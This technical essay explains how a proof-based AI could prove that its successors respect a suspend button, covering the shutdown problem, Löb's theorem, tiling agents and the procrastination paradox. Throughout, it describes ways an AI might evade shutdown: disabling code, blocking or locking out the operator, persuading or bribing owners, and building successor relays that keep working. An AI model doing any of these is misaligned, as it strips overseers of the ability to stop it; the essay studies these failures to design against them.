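# Proving that self-built successors keep a suspend button, and how far Löb's theorem prevents it

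## Background: suspend buttons, successors and agents that act on proofs

A suspend button makes a machine stop acting until someone releases it. Building one for an ordinary machine is routine. It is harder if the machine can write software, and harder still if it can write new versions of its own program. Any new program might lack the code that responds to the button, and nobody may be watching when the machine writes it. The designers therefore want an assurance that covers every program the machine will ever produce. The strongest known assurance for software is a mathematical proof.

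Suppose the machine itself acts only on proofs. Can it prove, before it builds anything, that its successor and every successor after that will stop when someone presses the suspend button? The obvious proof runs into Löb's theorem (1955), which limits what a proof system can establish about its own reliability. How much of the guarantee the machine can still prove depends on exactly how it states the guarantee.

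From here on, a *successor* is any machine the agent builds to act after it, including a rewritten version of the agent. A *descendant* is a successor, a successor's successor, and so on. The *parent* is the agent deciding whether to build a given successor.

### The shutdown problem

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, gave the suspend-button problem its standard form. Most of them worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group in Berkeley that studies the theory of safe AI. They consider agents that maximise the expected value of a utility function, a numerical score for each outcome. Under almost any such function, an agent scores higher if it keeps running than if it stops, so it has a reason to keep people from stopping it, even though no programmer gave it one.

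Soares and colleagues grant that it is easy to make a simple agent halt when someone presses a button. It is harder with an agent capable enough to consider its other options, such as disabling the shutdown code, physically blocking the button, talking the programmers out of pressing it, or building new agents that have no button. Rewarding the agent for stopping does not solve this by itself. If the reward is too low, the agent will still go to some trouble to keep the programmers from pressing the button. If it is too high, the agent will have an incentive to get the button pressed, and might do deliberate harm to bring that about. The usual requirement, which the philosopher Elliott Thornley states in three parts, is therefore that the agent shuts down when someone presses the button, does not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

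Those clauses concern a single agent. In an example from Soares and colleagues, an agent begins a construction project and writes the software that will run the heavy machinery. When someone presses the button, the agent halts, but the cranes keep running. On a literal reading, this agent violates none of the three clauses.

Soares and colleagues therefore add a requirement about what the agent builds. In their abstract, they ask that the shutdown behaviour propagate as the agent creates new subsystems or modifies itself. The fourth requirement in their general account of corrigibility, the disposition to cooperate with correction, is that the agent preserve the programmers' ability to shut it down and create new agents only if those are also corrigible. In their formal model, the fourth of five conditions on the utility function is that it favour building successors "only insofar as those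 agents also obey shutdown commands". The other four are that the agent stop on command, not prevent the button from being pressed, not cause it to be pressed, and otherwise pursue its ordinary goal. Nayebi (2026) still defines corrigibility by these five conditions.

None of the utility functions in *Corrigibility* meets all five requirements, and the most developed one fails the fourth. Soares and colleagues acknowledge that a solution may have to abandon utility maximisation, though they do not know what would replace it.

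### Agents that act on proofs

One alternative is to let the agent's decisions turn on proof of a fixed condition. Let C(a) be the statement that action a meets the condition, whatever the condition is. A proof-based agent takes action a only if it holds a proof of C(a). If it holds no such proof for any action, it does nothing. Failing to find a proof then costs the agent an opportunity, but it never leads to an action that nobody has checked. An agent of this kind that finds no proofs at all is useless and, in most settings, harmless. (In most settings only: a crane that does nothing while it holds a load over a street is not obviously safe.)

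Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, split such an agent into two programs. At each step the agent makes an observation o. The *suggester*, which may be arbitrarily intelligent and isn't fully trusted, then returns either an error or a proposed action a with a purported proof. The *verifier* checks the proof line by line. If the proof is correct, the agent takes action a. If the proof contains a mistake, or the suggester returned an error, the agent takes a fallback action that its designers fixed in advance, most naturally "do nothing".

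In their version the proof must establish the inequality

EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, f(o)),

where f(o) is the fallback action after observation o and EU is expected utility. The agent never has to calculate either side. It needs only a definition of EU in the language of its proofs. Fallenstein and Soares borrow a phrase from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who wanted a system that is "probably beneficial and almost certainly not destructive", and they divide the phrase between the parts. Being beneficial is the suggester's job, while the check on proofs, together with a harmless fallback, takes care of not being destructive.

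The argument that the design works has two cases. If the agent took the fallback action, it did exactly as well as the fallback. If it took another action, there is a proof that this action is at least as good. The argument assumes that whatever the agent's proof system can prove is true. A human designer who trusts ordinary mathematics will readily grant this assumption, but an agent that wants to repeat the argument about its own successor has to prove it.

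The agent will also want to repeat it, because building a successor is an ordinary action in this model. An action determines both what the agent does in the world, such as moving a robot's arm, and the internal state in which the agent will make its next observation. Rewriting the agent's whole program, or leaving it unchanged, therefore has to pass the same check as moving the arm.

The architecture does not depend on expected utility. If we replace the inequality with the statement that action a leads to no machine that ignores the suspend button, and let the fallback be to send no motor command and build nothing, we get an agent that might guarantee the behaviour of its successors. This is an application of Fallenstein and Soares's design that they do not make themselves.

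### Provability, soundness and Löb's theorem

A formal theory consists of axioms and rules for deriving new statements from old ones. Peano arithmetic, a standard example, has axioms for adding and multiplying natural numbers and for induction. A proof in a theory is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a rule, so a short program can check a proof using only the axioms and rules. Let T be the theory in which the agent writes its proofs, and assume T is at least as strong as Peano arithmetic. Fallenstein and Soares usually take T to be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory.

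Because a proof is a finite string of symbols, one can encode it as a number. "The number n encodes a proof of φ in T" is then a claim about numbers, and a computer can check it for any given n, just as it can check whether n is prime. The *provability statement* for φ, written □φ, is the claim that some such n exists, which is also a statement of arithmetic. The notation "T ⊢ φ" means that T does prove φ. This is a fact about T, whereas □φ is a sentence in the language of T, which T may or may not prove.

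T can establish a good deal about provability. Three facts are enough for what follows:

- If T ⊢ φ, then T ⊢ □φ. Given an actual proof, T can confirm that it is one.
- T ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). From proofs of "if φ then ψ" and of φ, one can assemble a proof of ψ, and T can show this.
- T ⊢ □φ → □□φ. This is the first fact again, except that T itself now proves it.

The list does not include the premise that the suggester-verifier argument relied on, that provable statements are true (□φ → φ). No single sentence of T can cover every φ, so the premise is an infinite family of sentences, one for each φ, called the *soundness schema*. Anyone who relies on T in practice accepts every sentence in the schema.

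Martin Löb showed in 1955 how little of the schema T can prove:

**Löb's theorem.** If T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

The converse is trivial, because a theory that proves φ also proves "if ψ, then φ" for every ψ. So T proves the instance of its soundness schema for φ exactly when it already proves φ, in which case the instance isn't needed.

The proof uses a self-referring sentence. A standard construction, the diagonal lemma, yields for any φ a sentence λ that T proves equivalent to "if λ is provable, then φ". Assume now that T ⊢ □φ → φ, and reason as follows:

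1. T ⊢ λ ↔ (□λ → φ), by the choice of λ.
2. T ⊢ □λ → (□□λ → □φ), from the left-to-right half of line 1 and the first two facts about provability.
3. T ⊢ □λ → □φ, because □λ already implies □□λ by the third fact.
4. T ⊢ □λ → φ, from line 3 and the assumption □φ → φ.
5. T ⊢ λ, because line 4 is the right-hand side of the equivalence in line 1.
6. T ⊢ □λ, from line 5 by the first fact.
7. T ⊢ φ, from lines 4 and 6.

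The proof uses the assumption only at line 4. It doesn't depend on what φ is about, so φ could be a sentence about motors or prime numbers.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case of Löb's theorem in which φ is a contradiction, such as 0 = 1. The sentence □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 is then equivalent to the claim that T does not prove 0 = 1, which means that T is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if T proves this sentence, then T proves 0 = 1, so a consistent theory of this strength cannot prove its own consistency.

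Adding the soundness schema to a theory's axioms does not avoid the theorem. As Fallenstein and Soares point out, the diagonal lemma allows one to write down a theory that contains its own soundness schema, but that theory is inconsistent. An inconsistent theory proves every statement, so a verifier that relied on it would have to accept any action that the suggester used the inconsistency to justify. Adding only the instances that seem useful does not help either. Suppose T could prove, for every action, that the action is at least as good as the fallback if T proves that it is. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that every action is at least as good as the fallback, so the agent would approve every action.

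### Why the parent cannot run its successor in advance

A parent can test a simple successor by simulating it and building it only if it behaves well, which may avoid questions about provability. But an agent usually builds a successor because the successor will be better at something, and then the parent can't simulate it. In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares call the underlying point the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. According to the abstract on the page for MIRI's *New report* (2015), an agent able to predict its smarter successors' actions in detail would already be as smart as they are, so it must reason about them abstractly.

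For example, the programmers of a chess engine that beats them cannot predict which moves it will play, or they could play as well as it does. They can still be certain that it will never move a bishop along a file, even when it plays moves they would never have thought of, because they have read the code that generates its moves and it produces only legal ones.

Textbook expected utility maximisation cannot use knowledge of this kind. In the model in *Corrigibility*, for example, the agent acts twice, with an observation O in between. It values its first action a₁ by the expectation of U(a₁, O, A₂(a₁, O)), where A₂(a₁, O) is the exact action it will take later. To score a₁, the agent must first work out its later choice after every possible observation. This requirement is harmless in a finite toy model, but a parent cannot meet it for a successor cleverer than itself.

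The parent can try to prove, from the successor's code, that every action a the successor takes meets the condition C(a). If the successor is also a proof-based agent, its code shows that it takes a non-fallback action only when its verifier has accepted a proof, so T can establish □C(a) for any such action. Moving from □C(a) to C(a) requires an instance of the soundness schema, □C(a) → C(a), and by Löb's theorem T can prove that instance only if it can already prove C(a).

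### How the problem arose

The idea of a machine that rewrites itself only on proof goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design from the 2000s. The machine runs a program that searches for proofs, and it may replace any part of its code, including that program, once it has proved that the replacement is useful according to a formal utility function. Fallenstein and Soares argue that the design inherits the problem with Löb's theorem. In their terms, a Gödel machine is a suggester-verifier agent whose fallback is to become, or remain, another suggester-verifier agent. Such a machine cannot prove that a successor using the same theory is even consistent. It also cannot prove that any rewrite is strictly better than its fallback. For all it can prove, the fallback is an inconsistent machine, which might by luck accept a false proof in favour of the best possible policy.

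Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, challenged other researchers with the difficulty in 2011. Two years later he and Marcello Herreshoff worked it out in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, after workshops at which the mathematicians Mihaly Barasz and Paul Christiano helped to refine the results. An agent *tiles* if its decision rule approves successors that use the same rule, and those approve successors like themselves, without end, as one tile repeats across a floor. The *Löbian obstacle* is that a parent cannot trust, on the basis of proof, a successor that reasons in the parent's own theory. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff do not claim that this difficulty will block AI. That seems right, because the obstacle rules out one kind of justification for a rewrite, but the rewrite is still possible without it. Programmers write programs that modify programs all the time,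 and mostly prove nothing about them.

Fallenstein and Soares (2014) added the opposite danger, that an agent which trusts its successors too freely can put off a task forever. Soares (2014), in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, took a proof that certain agents can tile if they can prove some basic facts about their environment, and adapted it to causal graphs, diagrams that show which events influence others. *Vingean Reflection* followed in January 2015 as the fourth of six reports that set out MIRI's research agenda.

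Formal proof may not be the right model for these agents, as the researchers who chose it acknowledge. MIRI concedes in the 2015 abstract that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs, but defends the model as the best then available for abstract reasoning about successors. In 2014, Fallenstein and Soares argued more specifically that logic is a poor tool for describing the physical world but a natural one for describing source code. They thought an agent that wanted very high confidence in some property of its next version would probably use it. Outside MIRI, Amin argues in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* that progress in program verification and language models makes it worth asking self-modifying systems to attach a proof to every change.

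Yudkowsky, Fallenstein and Soares worked on both the button and the tiling problem, but the published work treats the two mostly separately. *Corrigibility* handles successors through the choice of utility function, and the 2013 tiling paper never mentions a suspend button. The agents in the tiling paper prove that their actions serve a goal, but the paper leaves that goal abstract. Applying its results to the button therefore requires first stating exactly what a machine must do when someone presses it.

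## Writing the suspend property so that it can be proved

"Stop when someone presses the button" does not specify how soon the machine must stop, whether a machine that the agent has already built must stop too, or whether a stopped machine may go on thinking. A proof checker accepts only formulas, so the designers have to settle such points before the agent can look for a proof. If they settle one badly, a correct proof will not fix the mistake.

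### A world with levers and a button

Take a simulated world that advances in ticks. At each tick, a fixed rule computes the next state from the current state and the position of the suspend button, which is either up or down. Nothing is random and the button is the only outside input, so the starting state and the list of button positions determine everything that happens.

The world contains levers and an unlimited supply of spare parts. A machine has a program, a memory that can grow without limit, sensors, motors and an output register. If the program writes zero to the register, the motors do nothing. Any other number is a motor command, such as pulling a lever, picking up a part, joining two parts or switching on a finished machine. The world's rule copies the button's position to a sensor on every machine with a delay of one tick. It also keeps a log of which machine built which. Rewriting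 a program counts as building, so a machine that rewrites itself is logged as the builder of a new machine.

Nobody needs protection from machines in a simulation. The advantage of the simulation is that the agent's theory T can contain an exact description of it, because the world's rule is itself a program. The unlimited parts and memory matter too. Otherwise the world would have only finitely many states, and a parent could in principle check them all by brute force. (In principle only: 300 bits of memory already have about 10⁹⁰ possible states.)

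### The two definitions

**Suspend property** (H): from 3 ticks after someone presses the button until someone releases it, the machine sends no motor command.

A machine has the **inherited suspend property** (H*) if H holds for every member of every finite chain of machines that starts with it and in which each machine built the next.

These definitions are not from the literature, although most of their parts have precedents there. H is easier to check when restated tick by tick. A machine satisfies H if it never sends a motor command at a tick t when the button has been down at t − 3, t − 2, t − 1 and t.

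The deadline allows one tick for the signal to arrive, one for the program to react and one to spare. Another number would also work, but having no deadline would change the property completely. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) uses a definition of shutdown with no deadline. The paper acknowledges that an agent can therefore resist shutdown for a while, even by improperly influencing the decision to shut it down, as long as it shuts down later.

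The deadline also has to run from the press, on the world's clock. If each machine instead had three ticks from the moment it was switched on, a machine could rewrite its own program every two ticks and keep the motors running forever without any version missing its deadline. Under H, a machine that enters the world long after the press has no ticks left. It can comply without knowing how long the button has been down, by staying silent whenever its sensor shows a press.

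H counts every non-zero output as a motor command, which in this world would include a message on a screen. Otherwise a suspended machine could ask a passer-by to pull the lever. The machine may still read sensors and compute, since it has to notice when someone releases the button. It may even rewrite its program while the button is down, but the new version is a successor, so H* requires it to be silent as well. H restricts commands, not motion. A lever in this world stays where the last machine left it, but a real crane may need power to hold its load, so its designers would have to write a different H.

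The definition does not refer to what the program "decides". *Human Control* (2023) similarly models the shutdown problem with one variable for the agent's decision to obey and another for the shutdown itself. The second variable records whether the AI system "and any subagents" have shut down, so an agent that decides to obey but leaves a subagent running does not count as shut down.

H concerns a single machine. The natural way to extend it to successors is to call a machine safe if it satisfies H and builds only safe machines. This definition refers to itself and leaves some cases undecided. Suppose there is an endless line of machines that all satisfy H, and each builds the next. We can consistently call all of them safe, but we can also call none of them safe, because each would then be building an unsafe machine.

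*Working through a small tiling result* (2025) deals with the same difficulty in a toy problem. A program answers whether it would like some chocolate and whether it accepts a given program as its successor. A program is "good" if every finite sequence that starts with it, and in which each program accepts the next, contains only programs that accept the chocolate. H* is the same definition with silence in place of accepting the chocolate and building a successor in place of accepting one. H* classes the endless line as safe because no finite stretch of the line contains a machine that violates H.

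The toy problem comes from an earlier post, *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, which breaks the property into finite stages. A program loses in one step if it refuses chocolate, in two steps if it accepts a program that refuses chocolate, and so on. A program is a "winner" if it can't lose in any number of steps. One simple winner always takes the chocolate and rejects every successor. Likewise, a machine that obeys the button and builds nothing satisfies H* trivially, as does a machine that never moves. H* restricts what machines do, so any usefulness has to come from the agent's other goals.

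### Every violation shows at some tick

In 1977 Leslie Lamport divided the properties of running programs into two kinds. A *safety property* means that something bad never happens, so any violation occurs at some finite time and cannot be undone. A *liveness property* means that something good eventually happens, with no deadline, so no finite part of a run can show that it has been violated.

H* is a safety property. If it fails, some machine in some chain sends a motor command at some tick n, when the button has been down for the required four ticks. The record up to tick n already contains the whole violation, including the button positions, the log entries that connect the offending machine to the first one, and the command, so nothing that happens later can undo it.

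This argument also shows which kind of formula H* is. Let a finite history h be a finite list of button positions, and let C(M, h) be this condition:

*If the button is down at the last four ticks of h, then neither M nor any descendant of M sends a motor command at the last tick.*

A computer can check C(M, h) for any given h. It runs the simulation from the starting state, reads the descendants of M from the log, and inspects their output registers. Only finitely many machines exist at any tick, so the check ends. H* for the machine M is then the sentence

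∀h C(M, h).

The definition of H* quantifies over all chains and, through H, over all ticks. One quantifier over histories covers both, because a descendant that acts at tick n must have been built no later than tick n, through a finite chain of successors.

A sentence of this form, "for every number, a checkable condition holds", is a *Π₁ sentence*. A finite history can be encoded as a number, just as a proof can. A *Σ₁ sentence* has the form "there is a number for which a checkable condition holds". An example is "in the run where nobody touches the button, some machine eventually pulls the lever".

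If some machine pulls the lever, anyone who watches long enough will see it, and T can prove the sentence by running the simulation up to that tick. If no machine ever pulls it, watching never proves that. With H*, by contrast, a long enough search will find a failure if there is one, but testing never rules one out. There are 2ⁿ histories of n ticks, so a parent that tests its successor on every history of 20 ticks must run about a million cases and still learns nothing about tick 21.

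A proof can cover all histories at once, usually by using an *invariant*, a condition that holds at the start and that every tick preserves. But no algorithm can decide for every machine whether it satisfies H. For any program P, we can build a machine that runs P without sending motor commands and, if P ever halts, sends one at every tick from then on. This machine satisfies H exactly if P never halts, so an algorithm that decided H for every machine would also solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

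*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves a more general result of this kind about whether an agent ever turns bad. Giving the checker an oracle, a device that answers certain undecidable questions, only moves the difficulty up a level. The paper concludes that no oversight protocol of finite power can certify safety without a time limit. This conclusion applies only to protocols that must return the right verdict on every system. A proof-based parent can instead refuse every successor for which it finds no proof, including many harmless ones, and still certify some machines for all time.

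The Π₁ form of H* also means that a parent needs to know only that its successor's theory is consistent. The direct proof will use this.

### The procrastination paradox

Properties without a deadline cause a particular problem for agents that trust their successors' proofs. Yudkowsky wrote up the argument in 2013, and Fallenstein and Soares gave a version of it the next year. They describe an agent whose goal is to have a button pressed. We use a lever instead, to avoid confusion with the suspend button.

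The agent wants the lever pulled and does not care when. At each tick it can pull the lever or wait, and if it waits, it will be in exactly the same situation at the next tick, with the same program. It waits only if it can prove that the lever will still get pulled. Its reasoning runs as follows:

1. Suppose the agent waits. At the next tick, a machine with the same program will either pull the lever or wait.
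2. If that machine pulls the lever, the goal is achieved.
3. If that machine waits, it has a proof in T that some machine will pull the lever later.
4. Whatever T proves is true.
5. So some machine will pull the lever in either case, and the agent may wait.

The same reasoning is available at every tick. The agent therefore always waits, and the lever never moves.

Line 4 is the soundness schema from the discussion of Löb's theorem. In Fallenstein and Soares's formal version, pulling the lever has an expected utility of 1, waiting has the expected utility of the successor's choice, and the fallback action is to pull. If T contains its own soundness schema, the agent can prove that waiting is at least as good as pulling. If T is ordinary set theory, the argument fails at line 4, so the agent has no proof in favour of waiting and pulls the lever. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the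 Löbian obstacle as how set theory solves the paradox. They warn that a good way round the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

The argument doesn't depend on formal proof. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* rebuilds it with reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that give the probability of each output of a program, even one that consults the oracle. The agents are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and Bᵢ is the claim that agent i or some later agent acts. Agent i must act if the probability of Bᵢ₊₁ is below 1, and is otherwise free to act or not.

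Suppose that some Bᵢ had a probability below 1. Then Bᵢ₊₁ would also have a probability below 1, since it is the stronger claim. Agent i would therefore have to act, which would make Bᵢ certain and contradict the assumption. So every Bᵢ has probability 1, and no agent has to act. The oracle can consistently assign probability 1 to the claim that some agent will act, even if none ever does.

A commenter on that post attributes the mistake to a missing base case. Each agent passes the task to the next, but nothing in the argument shows that the passing ever ends. It would end in a finite universe, or if the first agent built some limit into the relation between itself and its successors. Another commenter finds the paradox hard to take seriously because infinite decision problems seem so unlikely to arise. That is a fair objection to the lever example, but a weaker one for a suspend button,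 where a delay of a few hours can cause harm.

### Suspending "eventually"

Neither paper applies the paradox to a suspend button, but we can do so by replacing H with the requirement that, if someone holds the button down, the machine *eventually* stops sending motor commands and switches itself off. Two different problems can then arise.

If the suspend property only requires each machine to stop eventually after the button is pressed, even a sound proof of it does not guarantee that the factory stops. For example, a machine might detect the press, work for another hundred ticks, build a successor and switch itself off, and the successor might do the same. Every machine in the chain then has the property, and T may well prove it, but the factory runs forever with the button down.

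The designers might instead require that all work by the whole line of machines eventually stops. The relay of machines would violate this property. But an agent that accepts its successors' proofs as true can reason as the lever-puller did. If it works for one more tick, its successor will either stop all work or have a proof that all work will stop later, so the extra tick does no harm. Every generation approves the delay for this reason, so work never stops and T has proved something false. No finite record of the factory could expose the error, because the stop could still come after the record ends.

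H* closes both routes. If the button is pressed at tick p, every machine in the chain must be silent at p + 3, including any that a parent has just switched on. This deadline supplies the base case that the paradox lacks. A machine can leave the stopping to its successor at p, p + 1 and p + 2, but not at p + 3, because the condition for that tick depends only on the commands that machines send at that tick.

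In *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, Henzinger (1992) observes that "something good will happen eventually" is a classic liveness property, but that with a deadline, as in "something good will happen within a certain time", it has many of the characteristics of safety. He attributes this to the implicit "liveliness" of time, meaning that the clock can be relied on to advance. H* relies on this as well. If the machine could stop the clock used for the deadline, the third tick might never come, and the machine could go on working without ever missing the deadline.

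### Faults that a correct proof does not reveal

A proof of H* shows that H* holds in the world that T describes, but not that H* is exactly what the designers wanted or that T describes the real factory accurately.

Some of these faults are in the formula. H applies only when the button has been down for four ticks in a row, so an operator who presses it for three ticks and lets go may get no response, even though the machines satisfy H. A latch that holds the button down would fix this, but someone has to think of it. Even careful readers can misread a short definition. When the chocolate problem appeared, one reader took "lose in n steps" to mean steps of computation and produced an apparent counterexample, a program that runs its parent to completion and then refuses the chocolate. In the post, a step was a generation of successors. A proof checker would have accepted a formula based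 on either reading.

The description of the example world does not allow for a cut signal wire. It says that the button's position always reaches every machine one tick later, and any proof of H* may use this as a premise. If the wire breaks in a real factory, a machine with a flawless proof keeps working. Rewriting H in terms of the sensor ("when the sensor shows a press") would be worse, because a machine could then comply by cutting its own wire. It is better to let wires break in the description and to have each machine stop unless it keeps receiving a signal that the button is up. Soares and colleagues (2015) wanted more than this. As *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) restates their conditions, an agent should also tend to repair safety measures, such as shutdown buttons, when they break. H does not require repairs. It also does not cover an operator who shouts "stop" from across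 the room, whereas *Revisiting the shutdown problem* replaces the button with a shutdown request that may come through any channel.

H* doesn't cover machines that don't count as successors. It identifies successors from the build log, so it covers a crane controller that the agent programmed but not one that the agent found in the yard and switched on. It also misses a conveyor belt that has no program and keeps rolling. In *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, shutting down presumably includes the AI's "associated tools/children/etc", but the post sets this detail aside because its subject is the agent's preferences. A proof would need to specify what the "etc" includes.

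*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) divides the requirement into two parts. The agent must not construct sub-agents that cannot be shut down, and its successors must themselves have shutdown behaviour. H* covers both sub-agents and successors if the agent built them. It doesn't clearly cover a descendant whose program an outsider has overwritten, because the log would list the outsider as the altered machine's builder and the chain from the original agent would end there. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* raises this case as an objection to simply copying safe values into every new agent.

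The hardest fault to repair is that the agent can prevent a press. H holds whenever nobody presses the button, so a machine can satisfy it by locking the operator out of the control room. The example world cannot represent this because its button positions are a free input. A proof has to cover every possible list of positions, and no machine can influence the list. To represent the locked door, the designers would have to model the operator as part of the world that machines can affect.

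They would then need a condition such as Thornley's, that the agent does not try to prevent or cause the pressing. C(M, h) is evaluated on a single history, but whether a machine prevented a press depends on what the operator would have done otherwise. Even comparing two runs may not settle whether it did. A commenter on *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* imagines a money-making AI that persuades the government to pay a monthly stipend to everyone who runs such an AI. The owner then has a reason not to press the button, and it is unclear whether the AI has earned money or bribed the owner. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* reports a related case from work on its own design, where an agent that provably satisfies all six of the paper's requirements may still do some "lobbying for other reasons".

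## The direct proof and the step that Löb's theorem forbids

A parent could try to argue, as a human designer would, that its successor builds only machines it has proved safe, that whatever the successor proves is true, and that the successor therefore builds only safe machines. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff examined this kind of argument in 2013 for agents with an abstract goal. The premise that whatever the successor proves is true is a problem for the button as well as for goals, but the proof about the button needs only a much weaker form of it.

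### Delegating a goal

Let G state the parent's goal, for example "some machine eventually pulls the lever". The successor takes an action b only if it holds a proof in T that taking b leads to G. Write D(b) for "the successor takes action b". Slightly simplified, the parent's argument for building the successor runs as follows:

1. If the parent builds the successor, the successor takes some action.
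2. For every action b, D(b) → □(D(b) → G).
3. For every action b, □(D(b) → G) → (D(b) → G).
4. For every action b, D(b) → G, from lines 2 and 3.
5. If the parent builds the successor, then G, from lines 1 and 4.

The parent can establish line 2 by inspecting the successor's code. Line 1 rules out a successor that finds no proof and does nothing. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, suggests two ways to secure line 1. If a slow brute-force method of reaching the goal exists, the successor only has to look for a faster one. Otherwise, the designers can define the goal so that an exhaustive but unsuccessful search counts as acceptable.

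The argument doesn't depend on knowing which action the successor will take, so it would work even for a successor much cleverer than the parent. But line 3 is the soundness schema for sentences of the form D(b) → G, so by Löb's theorem the parent would have to prove D(b) → G for every action b in advance, for instance by showing that b reaches the goal or that the successor never takes it. The parent would then have to do most of the successor's reasoning itself.

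Relying on a single finished proof is easier. Weaver imagines a machine that builds an assistant to prove theorems in the machine's own theory. When the assistant reports a proof of a sentence A, the machine learns only that A is provable, and it can't infer A from that. It can still establish A by checking the proof line by line, although it already knows the check will succeed. Sometimes it can't do the check, because it has a short proof that a proof of A exists, but the proof of A itself is astronomically long.

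A simple remedy for both cases is to let a proof of □A permit whatever a proof of A permits. Weaver considers delegated action harder. A parent that delegates action has to vouch for every judgement its successor might ever make, and most of the proofs behind those judgements don't exist yet.

### The same argument for the suspend button

We now replace the goal with the inherited suspend property, H*. Let s be a successor that stays silent whenever its sensor shows a press, and that builds a machine y only if it has a proof in T of H*(y).

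While s is looking for this proof, y is only a design, so H*(y) has to cover every run that starts with y just switched on, whatever state the rest of the world is in at that moment. The starting state has a finite description, so we can include it in the history h, and H*(y) still has the form ∀h C(y, h).

The parent wants to prove H*(s), and the direct proof has five lines:

1. H(s).
2. For every y, if s builds y, then □H*(y).
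3. For every y, □H*(y) → H*(y).
4. For every y, if s builds y, then H*(y), from lines 2 and 3.
5. H*(s), from lines 1 and 4.

Lines 1 and 2 come from the code of s. Line 5 follows because a chain that starts with s is either s alone or s followed by a chain that starts with a machine that s built. Unlike the argument about goals, this one needs no premise that the successor does anything, because if s never finds a proof, it builds nothing and H* holds. The proof depends on line 3, which is the soundness schema again, restricted to sentences about one property of machines.

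Nobody seems to have published this proof for a suspend button. The closest precedent is a game in *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1*, a forum post from 2012. The player starts with one point, and the opponent shows it a program. The player may take its winnings, destroy itself, or double its score. If it doubles its score, it also accepts the program, which makes the next choice when the opponent shows another program. A program is "safe" if no chain of accepted programs ends in self-destruction, so the definition of "safe" has the same form as H*.

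The post describes players that double only when they find a proof that the new program is safe. Let PA(0) be Peano arithmetic, and let each PA(n+1) be PA(n) plus the soundness schema for PA(n). A player that uses PA(7) will accept a player that uses PA(6), because it can infer "p is safe" from "PA(6) proves that p is safe". It can't accept a copy of itself by the same reasoning, because it would need to infer "p is safe" from "PA(7) proves that p is safe", which is line 3 of the direct proof.

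### Trusting proofs about one property

Line 3 needs only the part of T's soundness schema that concerns H*, but Löb's theorem prevents T from proving even that part. Let φ be the sentence "every machine satisfies H*", that is, ∀y H*(y).

1. T ⊢ ∀y (□H*(y) → H*(y)), by assumption.
2. T ⊢ □φ → ∀y □H*(y), because one more line turns a proof about every machine into a proof about y.
3. T ⊢ □φ → φ, from lines 1 and 2.
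4. T ⊢ φ, by Löb's theorem.

So T proves that every machine satisfies H*. But T also refutes this. Let ℓ be a machine that sends the command to pull the lever at every tick, whether or not the button has been pressed. By simulating four ticks with the button down, T can prove that ℓ sends a command at the fourth. Hence T ⊢ ¬H*(ℓ), and T is inconsistent.

The single instance for the machine ℓ is enough to produce the same contradiction, because if T proves □H*(ℓ) → H*(ℓ), then T ⊢ H*(ℓ) by Löb's theorem. Weaver gives the general reason. If T refutes a sentence, the soundness schema's instance for that sentence is in effect the claim that T is consistent. A parent that needs T to certify all of its successor's proofs about the button therefore needs T to prove T's own consistency.

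We could avoid the contradiction by restricting line 3 to harmless designs. But then, by Löb's theorem again, the parent would need its own proof of H*(y) for every design y that the successor might use. One proof can cover a family of designs if they share a piece of code that keeps them silent, but the parent then relies on that code instead of the successor's proofs.

### Consistency is enough for the button

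T could refute H*(ℓ) because ℓ misbehaves in a particular finite history. The same is true of every machine that violates H*, which limits how badly a successor's own proofs can mislead it.

1. Suppose that H*(y) is false. Then C(y, h) fails for some finite history h.
2. T proves that C(y, h) fails, since it only has to carry out a finite computation.
3. Suppose that T also proves H*(y), which is ∀h C(y, h). Then T proves C(y, h) for this particular h.
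4. T has now proved C(y, h) and its negation, so T is inconsistent.

If T is consistent, then, every sentence H*(y) that it proves is true. T can carry out this argument itself, because it can prove that it verifies the result of every finite computation. Write Con(T) for the statement that T does not prove 0 = 1. Then

T ⊢ Con(T) → ∀y (□H*(y) → H*(y)).

The right-hand side is line 3 of the direct proof. A parent whose axioms are T plus the single statement Con(T) can therefore complete the proof of H*(s) and build s. The parent doesn't need to know what s will build, how s will find its proofs, or whether anything else s proves is true.

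The argument uses only the fact that H* is a Π₁ sentence, so it works for every Π₁ sentence. The converse holds because 0 = 1 is a Π₁ sentence whose instance of the schema is equivalent to Con(T). Trusting all of T's proofs of Π₁ sentences is therefore equivalent to assuming that T is consistent.

Logicians call the soundness schema, or its restriction to a class of sentences, a *reflection principle*. Beklemishev (2005), in *Reflection principles and provability algebras in formal arithmetic*, used such principles to compare and classify arithmetical theories. *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* (2023) states that the reflection principle is equivalent to consistency when it is restricted to sentences that consist of "for all" followed by a particularly simple condition. The proof needs only a theory much weaker than Peano arithmetic.

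### Why T alone falls short

A different argument could do without Con(T) for some successors, such as one that never builds anything. But no argument in T can cover every possible suggester, and one example is enough to show why.

Let s₀ be a successor whose suggester only ever proposes the lever-puller ℓ. It searches through all proofs in T for a proof of H*(ℓ). If it finds one, it builds ℓ, and otherwise it goes on searching. If T is consistent, no such proof exists, because T refutes H*(ℓ), so s₀ searches forever and harmlessly. If T is inconsistent, a proof exists, since an inconsistent theory proves everything. Then s₀ will find it and build ℓ, and ℓ will ignore the button. T can verify both halves of this reasoning, so

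T ⊢ H*(s₀) ↔ Con(T).

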